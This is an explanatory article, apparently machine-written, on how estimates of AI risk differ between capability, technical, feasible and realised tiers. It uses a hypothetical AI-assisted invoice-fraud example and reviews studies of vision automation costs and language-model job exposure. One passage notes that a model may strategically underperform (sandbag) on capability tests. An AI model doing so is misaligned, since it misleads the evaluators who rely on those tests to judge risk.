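# Technical and Deployment-Constrained Estimates of AI Risk

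## What capability, technical risk and realised risk each count

An estimate of AI risk is an estimate of how much harm AI systems are likely to cause, usually over a set period and in a unit such as deaths, dollars or lost jobs. Analysts can base it on what a system does in a test, what people could afford to do with the system, or what people will do with it under the access rules, safeguards and defences now in force. These approaches can give results that differ several-fold for the same system, and people who disagree about AI risk are often comparing results from different approaches.

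The field has no agreed names for these four levels, so the names here are working labels. Capability is what an AI system does under the conditions of a test. Technical risk is the expected harm if people could use that capability without limits from cost, infrastructure, safeguards or defences. Feasible risk is the part of technical risk that remains after an analyst accounts for cost, equipment, computing power and skilled labour. Realised risk is the expected harm given actual access, safeguards, defences and behaviour. A deployment constraint is anything other than capability that limits use or effect, such as a price, a law or a human reviewer.

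### One system, three estimates of harm

These figures can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a language model can write emails that impersonate a supplier and ask a company's accounts clerk to pay an invoice into a new bank account. In a test, 40 percent of the clerks who read such an email agree to pay. One thousand fraudsters would like to use the model, each could send 200 emails a year, and each successful fraud costs the victim $10,000. If nothing stopped the fraudsters, the yearly loss would be 1,000 × 200 × 0.4 × $10,000, or $800 million.

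However, each fraudster also needs bank accounts to receive the money and hours of research to find out who supplies whom. If only 500 fraudsters can get the accounts, and the research limits each to 50 messages a year, the loss falls to $100 million.

Safeguards and habits then stop most of the attempts. The developer's filters block half of the requests, and company mail filters stop four in five of the remaining messages. Of the clerks who believe the message, nine in ten still telephone the supplier before paying, which exposes the fraud. Out of 25,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the loss is $1 million.

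| Tier | What enters the count | Figure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The test result alone | 40% of clerks deceived |
| Technical risk | Everyone who wants to use the model, with no obstacles | $800 million a year |
| Feasible risk | Bank accounts and research time | $100 million a year |
| Realised risk | Filters and the habit of telephoning | $1 million a year |

Realised risk is still a forecast, whereas realised harm is what banks and police have on record at the end of the year, perhaps 70 frauds totalling $700,000. Recorded harm can be lower than the forecast through luck, because victims do not report fraud, or because nobody can tell which emails a model wrote. The difference can be especially large for rare events. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no loss will be recorded.

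Published work does not always use separate terms for forecasts and records of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management organisation SaferAI write that risk models are hard to validate because there is little data on "realized risks" that analysts can link directly to AI. In the terms used above, these are realised harms.

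### The calculation and what a test contributes to it

The arithmetic in the fraud example follows a general form:

expected harm per year = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

Murray and colleagues build their models of AI misuse from four factors. N is the number of people or groups who attempt an attack, and A is the number of attempts each makes in a year. Each p is the chance of getting through one step of an attack, given success at the earlier steps, and D is the damage from one successful attack. The researchers estimate N and A separately because AI could raise N by giving more people a reason to attack, or raise A by letting each attacker work faster.

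AI researchers took this approach from older industries. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) build on methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Their likelihood formula has three terms: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. They place the results in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because AI has too little history to support precise probabilities.

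Some of the harm would happen without AI, so Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline with little or no AI use, then estimate how much AI changes each factor. If fraudsters steal $1 million a year with emails written by a model, and would have stolen $700,000 with emails they wrote themselves, the model adds $300,000 to the yearly loss. A related measure, uplift, is how much AI improves a person's success at a single task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have.

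A capability test bears most directly on the p terms, and only on those for steps the model carries out. The $1 million in the example was calculated from seven numbers (500 fraudsters, 50 messages, four probabilities and a $10,000 loss), and the test supplied only one of them, the 40 percent. It did not measure how many people would try, how often they would try, what the filters would catch or how much each victim would lose. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that the model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. Murray and colleagues similarly criticise AI developers' safety policies for setting thresholds for capability but not for risk itself.

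Capability can still change the other factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a higher chance of success per attack from a larger volume of attacks and from the ability to reach richer, better-defended victims. A test score does not measure the last two. To include them, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and then to estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. The experts give ranges with their estimates, and a simulation combines them. Expert judgement therefore fills the gaps in the formula, and the total can be no more reliable than that judgement.

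Two errors in this procedure lower the total. First, testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may strategically underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower every estimate built on the test. Second, they acknowledge that they treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, although more people may well try as success becomes likelier. For example, suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 attempts that each have a 1 percent chance of success and one with 3,000 attempts that each have a 3 percent chance. The expected numbers of successes are 10 and 90, which average 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts (2,000) by the average chance of success (2 percent) gives only 40.

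### When barriers fail together

The p terms can introduce a larger error. Suppose an attacker must get past four barriers, each of which fails one time in ten when tested separately. If the failures are independent, all four barriers fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the failures share a single cause, so that all four barriers fail whenever one does, the probability is 1 in 10. Testing the barriers separately cannot distinguish between these cases.

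Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show the same contrast with ten safety techniques that each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they coincide perfectly. Most real cases probably lie in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, splits the chance of joint failure into a common-cause part and an independent part. If a common cause defeats all four barriers 1 time in 100, and independent failures otherwise defeat them all 1 time in 10,000, the total chance of joint failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 99. That is roughly a hundred times the independent figure, almost all of it from the common cause.

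Evidence that separately built defences share failures is older than modern AI. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that different people had written independently to one specification would also fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents and again found substantial common failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding that, across many pairs of AI models, errors become more correlated as capability rises, which matters wherever one model checks another's work.

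The evidence is thinner for methods of training AI systems to behave safely. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven ways they might fail and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and contains no measured failure rates, so it gives a reason to distrust estimates made by multiplying small probabilities together but doesn't provide a correct figure.

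Defining p as the chance that a barrier fails against attackers who have passed the earlier ones partly solves this problem. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled enough to pass every barrier and the other nine pass none. Each barrier measured separately against all attackers fails one time in ten. Measured only against attackers who passed the earlier barriers, the later ones fail every time, and the product is correctly 0.1. Attempts can also depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns from 100 failed attempts before making the next, in which case a model with a constant chance of success per attempt understates the risk of an eventual breach.

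### Three older schemes with similar cuts

Energy analysts sort their estimates of solar and wind power in much the same way. They begin with the resource, the energy physically present. *Energy Technical Potential*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), defines technical potential as the generation achievable given system performance, terrain, environmental limits and land use, which serves as an upper bound. *Estimating Renewable Energy Economic Potential in the United States*, from the same laboratory, defines economic potential as the part of technical potential that would cost less to generate than the revenue available for it. Market potential also accounts for policy, regulation and competition from other energy sources, which Western Washington University's *Technical Potential Report* lists as market constraints.

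The drop from one level to the next can be very large. Deyette's (2015) *Department of Energy Analysis Shows the Vast Economic Potential of Renewable Energy*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that the NREL study put economic potential at between 0.4 and 13 percent of technical potential. Estimates of economic potential alone ran from about a third of US electricity generation to ten times the total, depending on assumptions, so agreeing on the level does not settle the number. OpenEI's *Renewable Energy Technical Potential Toolkit* warns that energy analysts have no agreed set of definitions either.

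Economic potential resembles feasible risk, and market potential resembles realised risk. Technical potential matches technical risk only loosely, because technical potential already subtracts land-use limits and technical risk subtracts no comparable limits. Energy estimates also don't have to account for an opponent, such as a fraudster who looks for ways around the rules.

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a river flood, hazard is how high the water rises and how often, exposure is the people and buildings in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the water damages them. A severe flood in an empty valley causes almost no loss. Touzet and colleagues call AI capability a proxy for hazard, but they take their methods from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, so they may not have taken the term from disaster research. Labour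 economists use "exposure" differently, to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect.

Risk management in organisations distinguishes inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards, from residual risk, which is the risk that remains after them. A bank might assess the fraud it would suffer with no checks on transfers and then the fraud it expects with the checks working. Inherent risk is usually closer to feasible risk than to technical risk, because a bank estimating fraud without its checks still assumes that criminals have limited money and time. Residual risk is close to realised risk, provided that the assessor also counts other people's protections. In the fraud example, the model's developer controls only the request filters, and an assessment that counted only those filters would give a residual loss of $50 million.

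### What can explain a gap between tiers

A wide gap between technical and realised risk may mean that constraints are working or that testers overrated the capability. Suppose that the clerks in the fraud test were volunteers with no money at stake, and that only 4 percent of working clerks would believe the same emails. Every figure in the table would then fall by a factor of ten, and technical risk would be $80 million rather than $800 million. The $720 million difference would be an error in the estimate, so removing every safeguard would not cause those losses. The direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to remove a constraint under realistic conditions and measure again. Nobody can run that test in full for the most serious harms, so analysts rely on partial experiments and expert judgement.

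Where a constraint does explain the gap, it may change as capability grows. Cost limits, for example, can move quickly. The US Department of Energy's *New Report* (2015) put the economic potential of additional renewable power in the United States at 250 terawatt-hours at 2010 costs and 820 at 2014 costs. In the fraud example, a model that researched suppliers could raise each fraudster's output from 50 messages a year to 200, which would raise realised risk from $1 million to $4 million while the test score stayed at 40 percent. If the same model could also get past mail filters and imitate a supplier's voice on the telephone, one advance would weaken several barriers at once, and their past failure rates would be a poor guide. Constraints can also tighten, since companies can use the model to screen their own incoming mail. An estimate of realised risk therefore needs a date and a list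 of the constraints it assumes.

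## Computer vision at work: what is possible and what is worth paying for

The fraud example used invented numbers to get from technical risk to feasible risk. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar calculation for job automation, using real wages and prices. It examines which visual tasks US businesses would save money by giving to computer vision, software that interprets images. In the paper, a task is "exposed" if such software could plausibly do it and "economically attractive" if the software would also cost less than the workers. Exposure corresponds to the technical tier and attractiveness to the feasible tier. Both are measured in wages paid for the tasks, which are only a rough guide to harm because a firm that automates part of a job may keep the worker.

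### Finding the tasks and the accuracy they need

The researchers started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks and links those tasks to 2,087 broader work activities. They picked 190 activities that computer vision might take over, such as inspecting items for damage. They reviewed the resulting 1,922 task-activity pairs by hand and judged 420 to be vision tasks, of which 414 occur in US non-farm businesses.

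Their rules were fairly strict. For diagnosing fractures from X-rays, they counted analyzing the image but left the diagnosis to the clinician. They excluded driving and flying, which need complex additional systems, and gauge reading, because a gauge can send its value directly to a computer. However, they judged exposure from written task descriptions and did not test a vision system on each task.

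To find out how accurate a system would have to be, the researchers surveyed people familiar with each job through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. The main question was how high a worker's error rate could be with the worker still counting as qualified. The researchers averaged about nine answers per task. They found nobody familiar with 33 of the tasks, so for those they used the average of the other tasks, 92 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that respondents may have only a vague idea of how many errors are acceptable.

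### The rule and the costs

A task at a given firm counts as economically attractive only if it is exposed and the machine costs less than the workers:

E = T ∧ (Cₘ < Cₕ)

T is true if the task is exposed, Cₘ is the cost of the machine, Cₕ is the cost of human labour, and ∧ means "and". E equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The share of exposed wages worth automating is then

F = Σ(E × Cₕ) / ΣCₕ

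with both sums running over every firm and every exposed task. The model compares costs alone because it assumes a system exactly as accurate as an acceptable worker, and therefore equally useful.

Svanberg and colleagues assume that a system lasts five years and that firms discount future costs by 5 percent a year:

Cₘ = engineering + data + training + Σ [(maintenance + new data) / 1.05ᵗ + (running + retraining) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

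The sum runs from t = 0 to t = 4. The factor 1.22 represents the falling price of computing, and the base case assumes one retraining a year.

Engineering costs $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year in maintenance, or about $2.87 million over five years, after discounting. These figures come from a single IBM project, which forecast time series rather than interpreting images. Data costs depend on the number of labelled images and the price of each. In the researchers' equation, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of images needed by about 320. About 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above 95 percent, where the researchers had no observations and so extrapolated. To estimate the price per image, they asked workers how expensive the data would be to collect and converted the answers into dollars with their own formula, up to a maximum of $31.25.

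The cost of human labor, Cₕ, is the wage multiplied by 1.449 to cover benefits and other employer costs, then by the task's share of the job and the number of workers. It is discounted over the same five years.

### Minimum viable scale

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. With benefits and discounting, the saving is about $95,000 over five years, and the engineering alone would cost thirty times that.

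Computing would cost only about $48 a year for each baker whose checking the system replaced, at the $0.34 an hour assumed in the model for a graphics processor. The obstacle is the fixed cost, which is the same for five bakers as for five hundred. The researchers use "minimum viable scale" for the point at which the machine's average cost falls to that of human labour. On the figures above, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to cover the cost of engineering, excluding data.

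Few firms are large enough to automate much of their vision work profitably. The median US employee works for a firm where almost no vision tasks are worth automating, and a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even at a company the size of Walmart, about 15 percent of vision tasks would be unprofitable to automate.

Across all firms in the model, tasks worth automating account for 23 percent of the wages paid for exposed tasks. Vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of all non-farm pay, so those worth automating account for about 0.4 percent. In the model, 36 percent of jobs include at least one exposed task, and 8 percent include at least one worth automating. Stackpole, in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article for MIT's business school, wrote that the barriers could leave about three-quarters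 of jobs unchanged. That estimate applies the wage ratio to jobs, but by the paper's count, 92 percent of jobs have no vision task worth automating.

### Cheaper systems and shared systems

The researchers varied their assumptions to see how far the result would move.

| Assumption | Share of exposed wages worth automating |
|---|---|
| Base case | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
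| Most favourable change to any single cost input | 33% |
| Free data and computing, with a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system per task for the whole US economy | 88% |

The base result is fairly robust to the cost changes tested, including an 80 percent cut in engineering costs, as long as each firm builds its own system. It depends far more on whether firms share systems. Sharing one system within a single industry group is enough to get most of the gain from sharing.

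Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would spread quickly. Firms may refuse to release the images a supplier needs for training, salespeople have to win customers one at a time, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans. They expected falling costs to matter more. If the cost of a system fell by 50 percent a year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If the cost fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

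The economic tier also responds slowly to price. In the 50 percent scenario, four years of halving cut the cost to one-sixteenth, but the share only about doubles. If costs fell by 20 percent a year, the same reduction would take about 12 years. Computing prices were falling by about 22 percent a year, but engineers and labelled images may not get cheaper too, and they make up more of the total cost as computing prices fall. *The last mile problem in AI*, the team's summary for Brookings, therefore expects a disruptive first phase, as firms automate what is already worthwhile, and then a slower one.

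The paper mostly distinguishes feasible from realised automation, but its forecast of job losses merges them by assuming that firms automate every task in the year it becomes worthwhile. Under the 50 percent scenario, automation would remove 6 to 8 percent of vision-task pay in the peak years. The paper compares this with the 11 percent of private-sector jobs that disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019. The comparison understates the difference, because 8 percent of vision-task pay is only about 0.13 percent of all pay.

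### What general models change

The 23 percent figure reflects the prices and methods of 2022 and 2023. It assumes that a firm fine-tunes an existing vision model, which means training it further on images of one task. The researchers gave two reasons why general models would still need this step. The first was that many workplace images are private, so a general model could not learn to recognise, for example, one manufacturer's own spare parts. This still applies to objects that outside developers have never seen. The second was a forecast that progress in general models would slow as training costs rose.

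Suppliers now sell general models that interpret both images and text, and charge by use. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) cites prices as low as $0.00025 per image, with no need to label training data for each task. At that price, a bakery that photographed its ingredients 1,000 times a day for 300 days would pay $75 a year. It would still need a camera, software to connect it and someone to act on the warnings. The bakery would gain if all this cost less than about $95,000 over five years, if the model was accurate enough, and if the owner could cut the bakers' hours by 30 percent of one job.

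The "free data and computing" row in the table comes closest to this situation. The share in that row is only 49 percent because each firm still pays for its own engineers, at about $723,000 over five years. If a supplier also spread the engineering cost over many customers, the share would move towards 88 percent. The 23 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for any task that a general model can do without fine-tuning. It is also a poor guide to language models, because language skills transfer between tasks more easily and researchers can observe use directly.

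### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that either a machine or a worker does the whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, drops this assumption and lets each firm choose how accurate a system to buy, leaving the rest of the work to people. Since each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, the cheapest choice may be a system that falls short of the required standard.

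To calculate how much labour such a system saves, they measure uncertainty about the right answer:

r = (U − A) / (U − R)

U is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, A is what remains after the AI system has classified it, and R is what remains when a person does the job to the accepted standard. The system saves a share of the visual work equal to (U − A)/(U − R). Suppose a part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so that U is ln 2, or 0.69. If A is 0.25 and R is 0.10, the share is 0.44/0.59, or about 75 percent. If visual work makes up 80 percent of the task, the firm saves about 60 percent of the labour cost, and it saves money overall if the system costs less than that.

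The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The main evidence is the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from psychology experiments that people's reaction times rise linearly with the uncertainty of a choice. Applying this law to a radiologist checking a machine's suggestion is a large extrapolation. Li and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

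To estimate costs, they fine-tuned a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. A small system replaced 80 percent of the visual labour in a two-category task but only 35 percent in a 500-category task. They then applied the results to the earlier list of vision tasks, using a new survey of 3,778 people and estimates of task complexity that the language model GPT-4o produced and five researchers checked.

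For firms acting alone, 10.8 percent of the relevant pay was worth automating, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. Adding the option of partial automation cannot by itself lower the share, so the fall from 23 percent must come from other changes. Li and colleagues raised engineering costs by about a fifth to reflect wage growth and assumed six retrainings a year instead of one. They also set required accuracy by workers' typical error rate, which is a stricter standard than the worst acceptable rate. The new figure includes only the labour saved, whereas the old one included the full wage for each task. The totals alone do not show how much each change contributed.

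The proportion rises to 96.7 percent when firms share systems within an industry group and 99.6 percent when they share them across the economy. These figures leave out the sales and data-sharing problems that made Svanberg and colleagues doubtful, so they are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. They also weaken Li and colleagues' main argument in the follow-up, that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, because full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Partial automation dominates only while each firm pays for its own system, or where the task is unusually complex. Zoologists, for example, may have to tell more than 250 kinds of animal apart, and none of their work was worth automating fully even with a system shared across an industry group.

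### Checking the projections

The follow-up does not test whether half of vision work became worth automating by 2026. It uses 2024 wages but keeps the earlier computing price. Its higher engineering cost conflicts with the 50 percent scenario, but that cost is the old IBM figure adjusted for wages rather than a measurement of what firms now pay.

Svanberg and colleagues compared their measures with past unemployment. Together, exposure and attractiveness explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months from 2010 to 2020. An older measure of automation risk explained 10.7 percent, so adding costs made little difference to the fit. The test also covers years that predate the prices in the model.

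Data on adoption offer a more direct check. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the fixed cost of training into a broader model of automation. The March 2026 draft fits that model to the share of US firms that used computer vision in 2023 and projects that 23 percent of firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will use it by 2035. The earlier 23 percent was a share of wages, so the match is a coincidence. The projection starts from actual behaviour, so it is closer to the realised tier, but data from 2023 cannot confirm a forecast for 2026.

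The firm-level model may not reflect how firms adopt AI. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey in which just under 6 percent of US firms used AI-related technologies. In the follow-up's firm-level case, fewer than 1 firm in 10,000 would automate any vision task. The survey covers far more than vision, but a difference this large suggests that many firms buy shared systems or use AI for purposes other than replacing labour.

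## Language models at work: possible tasks, observed use and employment

Svanberg and colleagues had to infer from wages and prices which vision tasks firms would automate. Language model use can be observed more directly through chat logs, survey answers, and the instructions people write for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. Measures based on this evidence are well below earlier ratings of what AI could do. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is, why it exists and whether it will last.

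### Four layers of exposure

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) sorts the existing measures into three layers and adds a fourth. Each layer is roughly a subset of the one before, since firms do not build every capability into a product and workers do not use every product.

| Layer | What it covers | Measure that Lee and colleagues use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What AI could technically do | An AI model's ratings of how well each task suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
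| Availability | What usable tools put within reach | Ratings of whether a language model with added software could at least halve the time a task takes |
| Observed | What workers use AI for | Records of work done with Claude, Anthropic's language model |
| Delegated | What workers have built into a set routine for AI | The match between job tasks and published instructions for agents |

To measure delegation, the researchers collected about 888,000 "skill" files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each file tells an agent how to do one kind of work. They used software to convert the files' short descriptions, and about 18,000 task statements from O*NET, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They averaged each task's similarity to all the files, then averaged across the tasks in each occupation, giving important tasks more weight.

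The resulting index runs from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers. Its values only rank occupations, so 0.19 does not mean that programmers delegate 19 percent of their tasks. For the same reason, subtracting the delegated layer from the observed layer does not show how much AI use stops short of delegation.

Lee and colleagues found that their index correlates more strongly with capability (a rank correlation of 0.56) and availability (0.47) than with observed use (0.26). They suggest that people take the trouble to set up an agent only where the technology works reliably, whereas anyone can try a chatbot on anything. The low correlation with observed use may be partly a statistical effect, because at least half of all occupations tie at zero on the Claude measure. A published file also shows only that someone wrote instructions, and the people who publish them tend to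 be technically skilled early adopters.

The availability ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues that many later papers use. Lee and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of available tools, while Anthropic treats a version of them as a measure of theoretical capability. Anthropic's label fits better, because the raters judged whether software could speed up a task without checking whether anyone sold such software. The ratings also leave out prices, laws and habits, so they are close to the technical tier.

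### Claude's coverage of job tasks

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study that compares these ratings with use of its own model, Claude. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The study counts a feasible task as covered if enough work-related use of Claude appears in Anthropic's data. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The study then averages the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each task takes, and calls this average "observed exposure".

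The ratings suggest that language models could be used for 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but the observed exposure of these occupations, based on use of Claude, is 33 percent. Part of the gap arises because the measure counts assistance half as much as automation. If people used Claude to assist with every task in an occupation and to automate none, its observed exposure would be 50 percent. Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent, and is 67 percent for data entry keyers. It is zero for 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders.

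One of the rated tasks is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues gave it the top score. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up but has not seen Claude do it. The reasons Anthropic lists for why use may lag behind capability in general include model weaknesses, legal limits, software requirements and human checking.

Anthropic also reports that 97 percent of observed Claude use falls on tasks rated as at least partly feasible, so the raters rarely called a task impossible when people were using AI for it. The figure doesn't show whether the tasks people don't use AI for are also feasible, and the size of the gap between feasible tasks and observed use depends on those tasks.

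Both figures could be too low. The study covers only Claude, so the 33 percent excludes programmers' use of ChatGPT. The feasibility ratings reflect the language models of early 2023, and newer models can do more. Employment projections offer some evidence that the usage data add information. For every 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth by 2034, while the feasibility ratings alone show no such relationship.

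### What workers report

A survey can cover every AI product and include people who use none. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those AI regularly helped with.

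By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". Adoption rates exceed 20 percent in more than 80 percent of occupations, but exceed 50 percent in only about 40 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks have rates above 50 percent, and none exceeds 70 percent. Average weekly hours among people who use AI at work stayed flat from late 2024. Firms show a similar pattern. Among those using AI in any business function, 57 percent use it in only one to three, according to a Census Bureau finding reported by TechInformed.

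These rates are shares of workers, while Anthropic's are shares of tasks, so the two cannot be compared directly. The two sources roughly agree on programmers, 81 percent of whom use AI. They differ sharply on data entry keyers, only 27 percent of whom use AI, and on customer service representatives, who rank second in Anthropic's list although only 30 percent report using AI. Both sources could be right. Much of the customer service work in Anthropic's data comes from companies that connect Claude to their own systems, and an employee whose employer automates calls this way may never use AI personally. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that workers may overlook AI built into other software, and treat their rates as a lower bound.

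Their main objection to chat logs is that the number of chats about a task depends on three quantities:

chats about a task = share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose two tasks take up equal shares of work and half the workers use AI for each, but one needs ten messages and the other needs two. The first task will generate five times as many messages, so an analyst who measures adoption by chat volume would wrongly conclude that more workers use AI for it.

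Classification adds a second error. An economics professor who asks for help with data is doing research, but a program that has only the chat to go on may classify the request as data analysis, a task that O*NET assigns to other occupations. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 percent of chats are classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the task shares in their survey and those in Anthropic's March 2025 data. Anthropic's exposure study partly avoids the first error because it measures whether use of a task passes a threshold, but misclassification could still attribute one occupation's use to another.

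The survey supports Anthropic's findings on medical work. Only 5 percent of workers who prescribe treatments or devices use AI for it, compared with the 25 percent predicted from the feasibility ratings. The absence of drug refills from the Claude data is therefore unlikely to be explained by who uses Claude. AI use is also lower than predicted in clerical work, where 8 percent of receptionists use AI, compared with a predicted 54 percent.

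Bick and colleagues explain such shortfalls with the rule that a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. Use can then fall short because the task has a barrier, such as confidential records, the worker lacks skills or incentives, or the raters overestimated the gain. The individual worker seems to matter a great deal, since the task alone explains about 11 percent of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44 percent.

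The same researchers show how adoption affects output. The output gain from each task is its share of all work times the adoption rate times the productivity gain among users. If a task makes up 10 percent of work, 40 percent of workers use AI for it and their productivity rises by 25 percent, total output rises by 1 percent. A feasibility rating is relevant only to the productivity gain, much as a capability test supplied only one of the seven numbers in the fraud example.

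### The employment gap for young workers

Output can rise without anyone losing a job, so the effect on employment has to be measured separately. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records from the company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

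Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The change comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

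Anthropic looked for the same pattern in a government survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young workers start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level, though this result is barely statistically significant. Unemployment among young workers in those occupations is flat. Some of the people firms didn't hire may have taken other jobs, stayed in their existing jobs or returned to education, so the 19 percent gap doesn't measure how many people are out of work.

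Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are several rival explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

Remote work is harder to rule out, because many jobs that people can do from home consist of the tasks language models handle best. If firms find it difficult to train beginners who work from home, they might hire fewer of them in these occupations even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, using other economists' data on which occupations people can do or actually do from home, and the gap persisted. They also argue that remote work would not naturally produce both the age pattern and the concentration in occupations where AI replaces tasks. Difficulty training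 beginners would produce an age pattern, however, so this argument depends mostly on the concentration. The researchers identify those occupations from Claude's chat logs, the kind of data that Bick and colleagues consider unreliable for ranking occupations.

Other evidence weakens the case for AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, although this could mean either that something else affects educated workers or that AI affects them most. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other studies found similar drops in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available only in the last weeks of 2022, so generative AI can hardly explain a drop that began earlier that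 year.

The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Such estimates were the main result in earlier versions, which put the decline at 13 and then 16 percent.

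Another weakness is that the 19 percent figure measures an observed outcome, but the study groups occupations by the feasibility ratings, which describe what AI could do. Across occupations, those ratings explain about 40 percent of the variation in the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues measured, so few workers use AI in some of the "exposed" occupations. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would test this more directly, but the adopters may differ in other ways that affect hiring.

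### A cap set by the cost of failure

One reason AI use might stay below capability in tasks such as drug refills is that a mistake could injure a patient. Gao and Huang (2026) model this idea in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. They had four language models score each of O*NET's work activities on two scales. The first rates how well AI could perform the activity alone, from 0 to 3. The second rates the severity of a failure from 1 to 5, where 4 means a serious risk of litigation and 5 means injury or death. A fixed table converts the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1.

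| AI's technical score | Severity 1–2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

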